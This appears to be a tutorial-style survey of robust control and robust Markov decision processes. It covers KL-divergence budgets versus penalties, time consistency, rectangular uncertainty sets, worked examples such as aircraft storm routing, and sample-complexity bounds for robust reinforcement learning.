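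The numbers agree because both problems compare the control cost with the squared size of the disturbance. A push of size h has a divergence of h²/(2σ²), so λ/σ² is the adversary's penalty per unit of squared disturbance. If some sequence of pushes adds more control cost per unit than this penalty, the adversary can gain without limit by scaling the sequence up. λ/σ² must therefore exceed the largest such ratio that the controller permits. *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) shows more generally that the worst-case LQG problem has a solution if and only if a corresponding H-infinity problem does.

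The table compares controllers for the cart. The nominal cost is the long-run average of ½(x² + u²) per step under the simulator's noise.

| Design | k | Nominal cost | Worst ratio of cost to squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LQG | 0.618 | 0.809 | 3.62 |
| λ = 4 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 2.74 |
| λ = 2.5 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 2.28 |
| H-infinity limit, λ → 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At λ = 4, the controller's nominal performance is about 3% worse, but it achieves more than half of the possible reduction in the worst ratio. The H-infinity limit raises the nominal cost by 24%. This is only one small system, but it illustrates why someone might prefer an intermediate λ to either extreme.

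### A budget that grows with the control

Petersen and colleagues replaced the exponential cost with an explicit KL constraint on the noise. They solved the worst-case problem in a general nonlinear setting, and also designed a controller that receives only noisy measurements. In the linear case, their controller consists of an estimator resembling a Kalman filter and matrix recursions like the one for P.

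Petersen explains how the constraint covers unknown dynamics as well as noise. The adversary's divergence over the whole task must satisfy:

KL(q‖p) ≤ expected value of [ ½ Σ z² + d ]

The constant d is a fixed allowance, and the designer builds the signal z from the state and the control. Suppose the real system contains an unmodelled effect that adds a push Δz to the noise, where Δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. When σ = 1, the divergence of a push is half its square, so this effect uses at most ½z² and always fits the budget. The budget is larger when z is large, which is when this kind of modelling error does the most harm.

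Petersen tested the idea on an unstable system with two state variables over 500 steps. He set z to half the control and let the disturbance enter through the same channel as the control, so in effect the motor might deliver anywhere from 50% to 150% of the commanded force. He solved the penalty problem for a range of multipliers λ and computed the guaranteed cost for each. The lowest guaranteed cost was at λ = 1.17.

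He then compared the resulting controller with ordinary LQG for constant values of Δ from −1 to 1. Ordinary LQG was slightly better when Δ was zero, because it is optimal for the nominal system, but the robust controller was much better over the whole range. A constant motor error is a natural but mild test, since the guarantee also covers errors that change over time and altered measurement noise.

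The search over λ also avoids the mismatch between budget and penalty that arose with the delivery robot's two routes. Petersen chooses the controller and λ together to minimise the penalised cost plus λ times the allowance d. Since both choices minimise the same quantity, their order doesn't matter, and the result solves the original budget problem.

### Setting the budget once, or charging at every step

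Economists disagreed about whether a budget for the whole future still makes sense to a decision maker as that future unfolds. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, distinguish two ways of ranking plans. Constraint preferences rank each plan by its worst-case value under one total budget set at the start. Multiplier preferences rank each plan by its penalised value at a fixed λ, with divergence penalised at every step.

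Preferences are time-consistent if a plan that looked best at the start still looks best later, after some of the uncertainty is resolved. Multiplier preferences have this property by construction, because today's penalised value depends only on today's payoff, today's penalty and the penalised value of tomorrow's state. Zengjing Chen, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider objected that constraint preferences lack time consistency.

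For example, suppose that the delivery robot will soon learn whether a lift is working, which has a nominal probability of one half, and that the adversary has a total budget of 1. Without discounting, the total divergence is the divergence of the lift's probabilities plus the divergence after each outcome, weighted by that outcome's distorted probability. If the adversary leaves the lift at 50%, it can use a divergence of 1 after each outcome. If it lowers the chance of a working lift to 1%, that uses 0.64 of the budget. The remaining 0.36 allows a divergence of 36 on the working-lift branch, because that branch has a weight of only 0.01. As the chance of a working lift falls towards zero, the divergence available on that branch grows without limit.

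From the starting point this is harmless, because the branch has little weight. But if the lift turns out to work, a planner who reconsiders every model in the original set, given that news, faces an adversary with almost unlimited power. The plan that seemed sensible an hour earlier now looks reckless, even though nothing surprising has happened.

Chen and Epstein address this with a separate budget for each date and situation, so that the adversary cannot move budget from one branch to another. Robust Markov decision processes commonly use this arrangement. Hansen and Sargent prefer to keep the single budget and carry the unused part forward as an extra state variable. The adversary can still redistribute the remaining budget across future events, but it cannot revise the probabilities of events that have already happened, and Hansen and Sargent see little appeal in letting it do so.

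Their critics replied that the remaining budget depends on how the adversary divided the total among all the branches, including ones that never occurred, and that it is unclear why anybody should honour that division later. Hansen and Sargent concede that their version requires commitment, but reply that a fixed schedule of budgets does too, and that neither theory is rich enough to explain where the commitment comes from. They also find that enlarging the original set of models until it becomes consistent would require infinite budgets for later periods.

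The disagreement matters less in controller design than this suggests. By the Lagrange multiplier theorem, a penalty can replace a budget if the adversary's objective is concave, its constraint is convex, its worst case is finite, and at least one distribution lies strictly inside the constraint. There is then some λ for which the penalty problem, with λδ added back, has the same worst-case cost as the budget problem.

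The same λ applies for the whole task. If one more unit of divergence did more damage at one step than at another, the adversary would move budget to that step until the marginal damage was equal at both. In Hansen and Sargent's recursion, the marginal value of the remaining budget therefore stays constant, so the controller doesn't need to track the budget and can use a rule that depends only on the physical state.

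Under a constant penalty per unit of divergence, the adversary still uses very different amounts in different states. In the one-step example at λ = 4, it uses 0.52 of divergence when the cart is heading for m = 3 and only 0.02 when the cart is heading for the target. Hansen and Sargent count this as an advantage over separate fixed budgets, because a single parameter determines how the divergence varies with the state, whereas with separate budgets the modeller has to specify that variation. Even if the modeller copied the separate budgets from the single-budget solution, the decisions would generally differ, because the adversary would then consider how its present choice affects the chance of reaching states with larger budgets.

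The equivalence holds only for the optimal rule and its worst-case dynamics. Other plans can still rank differently under the budget than under the penalty, because the λ that corresponds to a given budget depends on the plan.

A budget over an infinite horizon also needs discounting. With a finite undiscounted total, the adversary's distortions would have to fade, and a decision maker who kept collecting data could eventually learn the true model. Hansen and colleagues discount the divergence, which allows the model to stay wrong indefinitely and gives the decision maker a reason to keep fearing error.

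### Uncertain parameters along a trajectory

In a later robotics paper, *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions*, Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021) keep the single budget but apply it to the coefficients of the dynamics. They start from a Gaussian distribution over those coefficients, which they assume has already been learned from data. The adversary chooses a different distribution for each time step, and the divergences summed over the trajectory must stay within δ. An error in a coefficient multiplies the state or the control, so the adversary can change the next state more when the control signal is large.

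Their algorithm alternates between computing the worst coefficients for the current controller and improving the controller against those coefficients. A separate KL limit keeps each new controller close to the previous one, which stabilizes the alternation. Both updates have closed forms when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. For nonlinear systems, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear approximation around the current trajectory.

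The adversary's multiplier has a breakdown value here as well. Below it, the formula for the worst-case coefficients gives a negative inverse variance, so no such Gaussian exists. Abdulsamad and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary move in small steps, each with its own KL limit, until it has used the whole budget.

They tested the method in simulation against a controller that accounted for uncertainty in the coefficients but assumed that the distribution describing it was correct. One task was to move a 1 kg mass on a weak spring to a target within 75 steps of 0.01 seconds. Under the nominal dynamics, the non-robust controller was aggressive and reached the target sooner. Under the worst-case dynamics, it overshot badly, while the robust controller was barely affected. The adversary used most of its budget in the first 20 steps. They also tested a range of dynamics between and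 beyond the nominal and worst cases, and the non-robust controller performed better only in a small region around the nominal.

The other task was to drive a small simulated car with nonlinear steering to a goal position over 100 steps. Again, the robust controller was slower and gentler under the nominal dynamics, and much less sensitive to disturbance.

There are two reasons to read these results cautiously. First, Abdulsamad and colleagues optimised the test disturbance against the trusting controller and then applied it to both controllers. That disturbance was new to the robust controller, but the comparison did not test the robust controller against its own worst-case disturbance. Second, the budgets were large. For the spring, δ was 750, or about 10 per transition, which is enough to move the mean of a Gaussian coefficient by 4.5 standard deviations at every step. Errors of that size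 are very unlikely if the estimated distribution is even roughly right. However, the coefficients had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so a designer who suspects that the learning algorithm was overconfident might still want such a margin.

The adversary can also change the coefficients at every step, whereas an error in a robot's assumed mass stays the same throughout. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They adopted the time-varying form because each of the adversary's choices then affects only the steps that follow, which makes the backward calculation possible.

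## A budget at every state: robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process limits the adversary separately at every decision. Whenever the robot takes action a in state s, the adversary picks the next-state distribution from an uncertainty set U(s,a), which its earlier picks don't affect. With a KL budget, U(s,a) contains every q with KL(q‖p) ≤ δ, where p is the nominal distribution for that state and action. Chen and Epstein proposed similar separate budgets for economic models. Separate budgets are practical because a task of any length breaks into copies of the one-step problem.

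### The robust Bellman equation

The robust value of a state satisfies an equation that differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the minimum over q:

V(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s,a) of Σ q(s′)·[ r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′) ]

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui arrived at this equation independently. Iyengar's proof for a task with a fixed number of steps works backwards from the last step. The worst case from the present step onward is a minimum over the present distribution and all later ones together. The minimum over the later distributions can move inside the sum over next states only because the choice of the present distribution does not restrict them. Inside the sum, it is the robust value of each next state.

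When the task has no fixed end, the equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. As with a penalty, neither taking the adversary's minimum nor choosing the best action can widen the largest gap between two guesses of V. Discounting therefore shrinks the gap on every pass, and the guesses converge to the solution.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove that the value is the same whether the controller commits to a policy first, the adversary commits to its distributions first, or they alternate.

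They distinguish an adversary that fixes the transition probabilities once from one that can change them at every step. The fixed version fits statistical estimation better, because a confidence region for estimated probabilities relies on the assumption that they don't change. But it seems hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solve the changing version, which is never better for the controller. With discounting, the gap between the two shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows, and it vanishes over an infinite horizon. A stationary policy acts the same way each time the process returns to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by varying its response.

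### Robust value iteration

The algorithm starts from any guess of V. On each pass, it finds the worst distribution for every state and action by solving the one-step dual (with its search over λ), then sets V at each state to the value of the best action.

In a slightly changed version of the ramp example, a stalled robot rolls back to the bottom and tries again. Reaching the top still earns 10, and a fall still ends the job with nothing. With γ = 0.9, a stall is worth 0.9·V, where V is the value of standing at the bottom. The nominal probabilities are still 0.7 for reaching the top, 0.2 for stalling and 0.1 for falling, so the nominal value is 7/0.82, or about 8.54. The passes below start from V = 0, with a budget of 0.1 at every attempt.

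| Pass | Value of a stall | λ | New V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.0 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.37 | 8.8 | 6.22 |
| 3 | 5.60 | 8.5 | 6.54 |
| 4 | 5.88 | 8.5 | 6.61 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 8.5 | 6.62 |

The values converge to 6.625, where the adversary makes the robot fall on 24% of its attempts. Although the budget is fixed, λ changes from pass to pass because the damage a unit of divergence can do depends on the current values. In a larger problem λ would also differ between states and actions, so the algorithm has to search for it each time.

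The robot now has a second action, a lift that always works. The lift takes four steps, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Ordinary value iteration chooses the ramp, and robust value iteration chooses the lift.

To get within ε of the best robust value, Nilim and El Ghaoui stop when no state's value has changed by more than (1 − γ)ε/(2γ) in a pass, and they solve each inner problem to the same accuracy. For ε = 0.01 on the ramp, that threshold is about 0.00056, and the algorithm stops after eight passes.

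### Routing an aircraft around a storm

Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong, in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, tried the method on a problem where the nominal probabilities were known to be poor. Weather accounted for about 80% of US air traffic delay in both June 2000 and June 2001. The storm forecasts that airlines relied on had a false alarm rate of 0.75, while the Federal Aviation Administration wanted at most 0.20, and a detection probability of 0.28, while it wanted at least 0.80.

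In the simulation, an aircraft flies 360 nautical miles at 480 knots. A storm may cover a strip 8 miles wide and 384 miles long that crosses its path a little short of halfway. The forecast updates every 15 minutes, and the pilot knows the weather within 15 minutes' flight. Between updates, an existing storm persists with probability 0.80 and a new one forms with probability 0.25. The state combines the weather with the aircraft's position on a grid of 8-mile squares, and an action is the point to fly to before the next update.

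The uncertainty set came from counts of past transitions, 100 from each weather state. It contained every set of probabilities under which those counts were likely enough, which amounts to a KL budget with the arguments reversed, KL(p‖q) ≤ δ. The worst case then takes a different form. Writing C(s′) for the distance still to fly from s′, it is:

q(s′) = λ·p(s′) / (μ − C(s′))

The denominator is smaller for longer remaining distances, so they become more likely. Once μ is fixed, λ follows directly from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Nilim and colleagues therefore ran their bisection over μ, whereas with the ordinary KL budget one can eliminate μ and search over λ.

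They compared three strategies. Conventional practice, which treats the predicted storm as a solid obstacle, caused a delay of 51.5% of the nominal flight time. That is roughly what the geometry implies, since the shortest path around either end of the strip is 47% longer than the straight line. A plan that trusted the storm probabilities had a delay of 8.02% when they were correct and at least 25.1% when they contained errors. The robust plan's delay was "almost 10%" lower, apparently meaning ten percentage points of flight time. Planning took 8.32 seconds with robustness and 3.83 without.

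The experiment covers one aircraft and one storm, and the reported delays seem to be computed from the uncertainty set, not from recorded weather. Most of the gain over conventional practice came from planning with probabilities, which the non-robust plan also did. The running-time result is better supported, although the number of weather states doubles with each additional storm. Nilim and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about ten storms.

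### When the best policy has to randomise

All of this assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular. A set is rectangular by state and action, or sa-rectangular, if the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. The whole set is then the Cartesian product of the sets U(s,a), just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) weakened the assumption to rectangularity by state, or s-rectangularity. The adversary still chooses independently at different states, but its choices for the actions available in one state can depend on each other. For example, one gust might affect both of a robot's routes out of a room.

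With an sa-rectangular set, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. The adversary minimises separately for each action, so the robust value of a random mixture is the weighted average of the actions' robust values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Iyengar uses this to show that the best policy can be deterministic and depend only on the current state (and, if the horizon is finite, on the time).

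That argument fails for s-rectangular sets, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. From a base state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the second action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the base state. Suppose the adversary can choose any p between 0 and 1 but must use the same p for both actions. If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary sets p = 0, and if it always takes the second, the adversary sets p = 1. Either way, the policy gets no reward. A policy that picks between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and with γ = 0.9 its value is 2.37. If the adversary could choose p separately for each action, it would make both lead to the bad state, and every policy would have value 0.

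Grand-Clément's notes formally connect the two kinds of rectangularity to two kinds of game. An sa-rectangular adversary in effect moves after seeing the controller's action, whereas an s-rectangular adversary moves at the same time as the controller and knows only the probability of each action. Hiding the action by randomising therefore helps the controller only against an s-rectangular adversary.

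The best amount of randomising depends on the uncertainty set. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact amount when the budget at each state limits a norm of the change in transition probabilities. For the Euclidean norm, the best policy never takes actions whose nominal value is below the state's robust value. It takes each of the others with probability proportional to how far its nominal value exceeds that robust value.

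Suppose two actions are worth 9.5 and 9, and an adversary can lower the value of either one by 1 if it uses its whole budget on that action. A deterministic policy can then guarantee 8.5. Taking the better action 69% of the time and the other 31% guarantees 8.59, because the adversary has to divide its budget between them. This gain is small, and Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find that s-rectangular sets generally need more data. Grand-Clément also points out that a randomised rule is hard to defend to practitioners in a field like healthcare, where it would mean choosing treatments at random.

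### What independence costs

Both forms of rectangularity let the adversary use a different model in each state. Suppose a drone has to make two landings, and an unknown wind parameter θ is either 0.4 or 0.6. The first landing succeeds with probability θ. The second succeeds with probability 1 − θ, because its pad faces the other way. The expected number of successes is θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for either value of θ.

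A rectangular adversary sets θ = 0.4 for the first landing and θ = 0.6 for the second. Each landing then succeeds with probability 0.4, so the expected number of successes is 0.8. No single wind produces this combination, but the smallest rectangular set that contains both winds also contains it. The error can change the decision. If a sheltered route had a guaranteed value of 0.9, a rectangular planner would take it, although the windy route is worth 1.0 in every case the designer thinks possible.

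The same thing happens in the storm problem. By Nilim and colleagues' formula, a joint 95% confidence region for the two weather probabilities allows the log-likelihood of the counts to fall about 3.0 below its maximum. If the adversary uses all of this drop on storm persistence, it can raise that probability from 0.80 to about 0.885. If it uses all of it on storm formation, it can raise that probability from 0.25 to about 0.36. The joint region excludes doing both. But the planning algorithm gives each weather state the full 3.0, so its adversary can do both, for a total drop of 6.0. The robust value is still a valid lower bound, but it guards against a wider set than the 95% region.

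The excess grows with the number of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball, in which large errors in some places leave less room for errors elsewhere, with the box around it. In two dimensions the ball fills 79% of the box, but in ten dimensions it fills only 0.25%. Nearly all of the ten-dimensional box's volume is near its corners, where many errors are large at once.

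Volume is a loose measure of pessimism, though. The adversary uses only the worst point in the set, and a policy may never visit most of the states where the box is too large. In the drone example, the rectangular set has just four combinations instead of two, but the extra two lower the value by a fifth.

Iyengar had already conceded that rectangularity is not always appropriate and is especially troublesome over an infinite horizon, though he argues that the effects are not serious if the decision maker has to use a stationary policy. That defence doesn't help with the drone, which visits each pad once and cannot exploit a varying policy. A better defence is that some errors are independent. If the wind can change between the two landings, the right answer is 0.8, and 1.0 is too optimistic.

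### Why the general problem is hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that dropping the assumption and letting the adversary choose from whatever joint set the designer believes in makes the problem strongly NP-hard, even when the set is convex. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

The drone example helps show why. Suppose θ can take any value from 0 to 1, and the drone receives a reward only if both landings succeed. The expected reward is θ(1 − θ), which is zero only when θ is 0 or 1, so requiring a zero expected reward turns a continuous unknown into a choice between two values.

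Now imagine a hundred such pairs of landings, each with its own θ, where the drone starts at one of them at random. Linear constraints link the θs. For example, three particular θs must sum to at most 2. The worst-case payment is zero exactly when some assignment of zeros and ones satisfies all the constraints. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is integer programming, a standard NP-hard problem. Rectangularity rules this construction out, because it doesn't allow the same θ to appear in both landings of a pair.

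The drone in this construction has no decisions to make, so the hardness comes entirely from finding the worst case for a fixed policy. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows a kind of converse, that if dynamic programming can evaluate every stationary policy against an uncertainty set, the best stationary policy can also be computed efficiently.

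Without rectangularity, the best policy may also have to depend on past events. For instance, if a drone fails its first landing and can choose between other pads, the failure is some evidence about the wind, but a policy based only on the drone's current position can't use it.

### Which other sets still allow dynamic programming

Researchers have looked for sets between these extremes that allow some coupling between states but still give a Bellman equation. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets work with dynamic programming for all rewards.

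Their argument depends on a property they call simultaneous solvability. A Bellman update involves a separate minimisation for each state. If the set couples the states, the update is right only when a single choice by the adversary solves all of these minimisations. In the drone example, the minimum is at θ = 0.4 for the first landing and θ = 0.6 for the second, so no single θ solves both.

Some coupled sets have this property when rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. The best known are r-rectangular sets, in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of r underlying distributions, and the adversary chooses each of those independently. Suppose that wind carries a drone to the left bay with probability θ and to the right bay otherwise, whichever of two platforms it took off from. If the immediate reward doesn't depend on which bay the drone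 reaches, only the bays' future values matter, so the same θ is worst at both platforms and the Bellman equation gives the right value. But if the drone earns a reward for moving from the first platform to the left bay, and another for moving from the second platform to the right bay, the worst θ can differ between the platforms, and the Bellman equation then gives the wrong value.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this does not escape rectangularity, even partially. Whenever a coupled set works with dynamic programming in this weaker sense, some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case value. For r-rectangular sets, it is the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. The coupling may describe the statistics better, but it does not give a less pessimistic assessment than that rectangular set does. Grand-Clément's later notes also treat rectangularity as a minimal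 condition for a single policy to be best from every starting state.

These results concern the original state space. A planner can sometimes recover a Bellman equation by enlarging that space, as Hansen and Sargent did when they carried an unused budget forward as a state variable. A k-rectangular set keeps the enlargement manageable because, whatever the adversary has done so far, its remaining choices form one of at most k sets. In the drone example there are two. If the adversary used θ = 0.4 for the first landing, it must use 0.4 for the second, and likewise for 0.6. A calculation that tracks which value applies gives 0.4 + 0.6 or 0.6 + 0.4, both equal to the correct 1.0. However, the problem becomes larger and the policy depends on history. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, researchers had studied k-rectangular sets only for finite horizons.

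A related idea, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits the number of states in which the dynamics can differ from the nominal ones. Suppose that the delivery robot has to cross ten separate tiled floors, each with a 5% nominal chance of a fall, and that a budget of 0.05 lets the adversary raise this to 13.2%. The robot completes the trip 60% of the time under the nominal dynamics. A rectangular adversary reduces that to 24%, and one that can interfere with only two floors reduces it to 50%. The only extra information to track is the number of interventions left. Both the limit of two floors and the budget of 0.05 are judgements about the building.

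Kumar, Gupta and colleagues instead use a single budget, measured by a norm, for all states and actions. They show that the resulting uncertainty set is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets. In effect, the adversary first divides its budget among the state-action pairs, then chooses the worst transitions for each pair within its share, as in the ordinary rectangular problem. If it divides a Euclidean budget evenly among 100 pairs, each gets a tenth of what the enclosing rectangular set would allow.

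For each division the answer has a known formula, but searching over divisions remains difficult, and their algorithm evaluates a fixed policy without finding the best one. They also argue that the NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to these sets, because the proof needs many separate linear constraints and a norm budget imposes only one. This removes a reason to think the problem is intractable but doesn't show that it is tractable, and they call these problems only "potentially tractable".

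## Learning from samples with a fixed penalty or a fixed budget

Robust value iteration requires the nominal probabilities p, but a learner often has only samples, each recording a state, the action taken there, and the next state. The samples come from the nominal environment, so the learner has to infer the worst case without seeing what the adversary would do.

With a fixed penalty, the inference starts from a compact formula. Suppose that the reward r depends only on the current state and action, and write Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then:

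Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − γλ·log E[ exp(−V(s′)/λ) ]

The expectation is over nominal next states, and V(s′) is the largest Q-value in s′. The right-hand side is the Bellman target, which a learning algorithm moves its estimate of Q towards. On the ramp at λ = 5, with a reward of −1 for the energy used in the climb and γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 6.58 = 4.92. Without an adversary it would be −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2.

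Researchers call a decision process with this kind of penalty a regularised, penalised or soft robust Markov decision process. With a budget instead of a penalty, the algorithm would also have to search for λ at every state and action.

### The same values from risk aversion

In the ramp example, planning against a KL adversary gave the same number as trusting the simulator and being risk-averse. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that this equivalence holds for whole decision processes and for many kinds of penalty.

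A convex risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain payoff and satisfies three conditions. A payoff that is at least as good in every outcome can't be riskier. Adding a sure amount m lowers the risk by m. A blend of two payoffs carries no more risk than the same blend of their separate risks. By a standard duality theorem, every such measure equals the best value an adversary can achieve by choosing a distribution q to maximize the expected loss minus a penalty that depends on q. For the entropic risk measure, λ·log E_p[exp(−V/λ)], the penalty is λ·KL(q‖p), where p is the original distribution of outcomes.

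In the risk-sensitive version of a decision process, the value of an action is its reward minus γ times the risk of the next state's value. Zhang and colleagues show that every policy has the same value in this process as in the robust process with the matching penalty. A hard budget is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it. As with separate budgets, the best policy can be deterministic, and the adversary gains nothing by varying its response.

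The risk aversion here applies one step at a time with a constant λ, so the same rule stays optimal throughout. A person who instead applied an exponential utility function to the total discounted return would grow less cautious as the task went on, because discounting shrinks later rewards, which has the same effect as dividing λ by γ at every step.

The equivalence helps a learner because the risk-sensitive formula contains only a nominal expectation, which the learner can estimate from nominal samples. An alternative is to improve the policy directly by following the gradient of its robust value. Zhang and colleagues prove that this reaches the best robust policy in small problems where the gradient can be computed exactly. But the gradient is an average over trajectories from the worst-case dynamics, and the learner has no such trajectories, so Zhang and colleagues estimate values instead.

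### One price, different budgets

As with the cart, a fixed λ lets the adversary use different amounts of divergence in different states. A second ramp might have the same probabilities, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but half the values, V = (5, 2.5, 0). At λ = 5, the adversary uses a divergence of 0.335 on the first ramp and 0.072 on the second. The chance of a fall rises from 10% to 37% on the first ramp and 21% on the second. Exponential tilting depends only on the ratio V/λ, so halving the values has the same effect as doubling λ.

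With a fixed budget, the distortion is the same on both ramps and the multiplier λ differs. If δ = 0.1, the chance of a fall rises to 23% on both, and λ is 8.62 on the first and 4.31 on the second. The budget adversary therefore interferes just as much where little is at stake, while the penalised adversary interferes most in the states where it does the most harm.

Whether a budget or a penalty is better depends on what the designer knows. A budget suits a designer with evidence about the size of the errors, such as counts of past transitions, because that evidence doesn't depend on rewards. A budget also has no units, whereas the penalty coefficient λ is in units of reward, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to multiply λ by 100 to keep the same adversary. Zhang and colleagues recommend a penalty when nobody has specified an uncertainty set, which is common in practice.

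The two forms also give different guarantees. A budget guarantees the robust value for all dynamics within δ and nothing beyond. The penalised value is a minimum over every q, so the return under any q is at least the penalised value minus λ times the divergence (discounted and summed over the steps of a longer task). On the ramp at λ = 5, the return is at least 6.58 − 5·KL(q‖p). This bound is 6.08 at a divergence of 0.1, slightly less than the 6.39 that a budget of 0.1 guarantees. At a divergence of 0.2 the bound is 5.58, while the budget of 0.1 gives no guarantee. I expect most designers to find the penalty's guarantee more useful when they are unsure how wrong the simulator is.

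### Rare bad outcomes

Suppose an action leads to a trap of value 0 with probability 0.001, and every other outcome is worth 10. At λ = 1, Z = 0.001 + 0.999 × exp(−10) = 0.001045, so the penalised value is 6.86. The adversary raises the probability of the trap to 96%.

A learner that draws 100 samples misses the trap about 90% of the time, and its estimate of the penalised value is then 10. If the trap appears once, its estimated probability is 0.01 and the value estimate is 4.60. No set of 100 samples gives an estimate near the true value of 6.86. The estimate is usually too high, and its average is about 9.5.

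The same data are enough for ordinary reinforcement learning. The nominal value is 9.99, and the learner would estimate 10 if it missed the trap and 9.90 if it saw the trap once. Estimating the nominal value with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10 samples, while estimating the penalised value that precisely takes about 91,000. With a weaker adversary, at λ = 10, the penalised value takes about 29 samples.

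The difficulty comes from the logarithm, which turns a small error in Z into an error about λ/Z times as large in the penalised value. If values range from 0 to V_max, Z can be as small as exp(−V_max/λ), so the multiplier can be as large as λ·exp(V_max/λ). With V_max = 10, this maximum is about 22,000 at λ = 1 and 27 at λ = 10. It is smallest when λ equals V_max, growing slowly as λ increases from there and rapidly as λ falls toward zero.

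We can also limit the error by shifting all the values so that the worst outcome has value 0, since adding a constant to every value doesn't change the worst-case distribution. If that outcome has a nominal probability of at least x, then Z is also at least x, and the multiplier is at most λ/x. For the trap, 1/x is 1,000, which is much smaller than 22,000 and close to the true 1/Z of 957.

With a penalty, the designer chooses λ and can keep it away from zero, but with a budget, λ comes out of the calculation and may be so small that the exponential limit is of little use. He and colleagues therefore assume a positive lower limit on the nominal probabilities of possible transitions when they analyse a KL budget, but not when they analyse a KL penalty.

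Rare outcomes also cause problems for Q-learning, which updates its estimate after every transition without storing a model of the environment. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) a little towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the one next state that occurred. This works because these single-sample targets average out to the right answer. If a learner puts a single sample into the penalised formula, the logarithm and exponential cancel, since −λ·log exp(−V/λ) = V, and the algorithm learns the ordinary values, as if there were no adversary. Robust Q-learning therefore has to estimate the expectation before taking its logarithm.

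### How many samples a KL budget requires

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* studies problems with finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary with a separate budget δ for each state-action pair. The learner has a simulator that samples a next state from the nominal model for any pair, so it never has to navigate to hard-to-reach states. It draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the nominal transition probabilities p from the observed frequencies, and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. The sample complexity is the total number of samples needed to guarantee, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best.

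Early bounds contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.9 this factor is about 22,000, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 10⁴³. Later analyses replaced it with powers of 1/x, where x is again the smallest positive nominal probability. The best earlier bound in the paper's comparison, ignoring constants and logarithms, was:

|S||A| / ( x·(1 − γ)⁴·ε² )

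Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Methods that store no model, including robust Q-learning, have worse bounds. Their dependence on x improved from 1/x⁶ to 1/x³ and then to 1/x, and each bound also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵. For x = 0.001, the first improvement shrinks the term in x by a factor of a billion. These are upper bounds on the number of samples the algorithms need, so some of the improvement reflects better proofs rather than better algorithms.

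Even the best earlier bound had an obvious flaw. As δ approaches zero the adversary disappears, and ordinary reinforcement learning needs only |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, with no dependence on x. The new upper bound corrects this. For δ up to 1, it multiplies the ordinary sample complexity by:

min{ exp(2δ/x), 1 + 2√δ/x, 2/x } + √δ/(1 − γ)

If δ is below both x and (1 − γ)², this factor is at most a constant, so a very weak adversary barely increases the sample requirement. For δ between 1 and log(1/x), the factor is 1/x + exp(δ)/(1 − γ). The proof relates the error in the worst-case calculation to the variance of the values under the worst-case dynamics.

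A lower bound shows how many samples any algorithm needs on the hardest problems. The proof constructs two decision processes that are hard to tell apart from samples but need different policies. With too few samples, every algorithm has more than a one-in-eight chance of failing on at least one of them. For δ between 1 − γ and log(1/x), and under mild conditions on γ, ε and x, the lower bound multiplies the ordinary sample complexity by:

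max{ 1, δ·exp(δ)/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/x }

The last term shows that the dependence on x is inherent to the problem, not just a weakness of earlier proofs. For smaller budgets, the paper uses an earlier lower bound equal to the ordinary sample complexity.

The table applies the paper's rates to γ = 0.9 and x = 0.001. The entries are multiples of |S||A|/ε². Only their orders of magnitude are meaningful, because the rates omit constants and logarithms.

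| Budget δ | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 316,000 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 707,000 | 25,000 | 28 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 546,000 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 4,030,000 | 4,030,000 | 1 |

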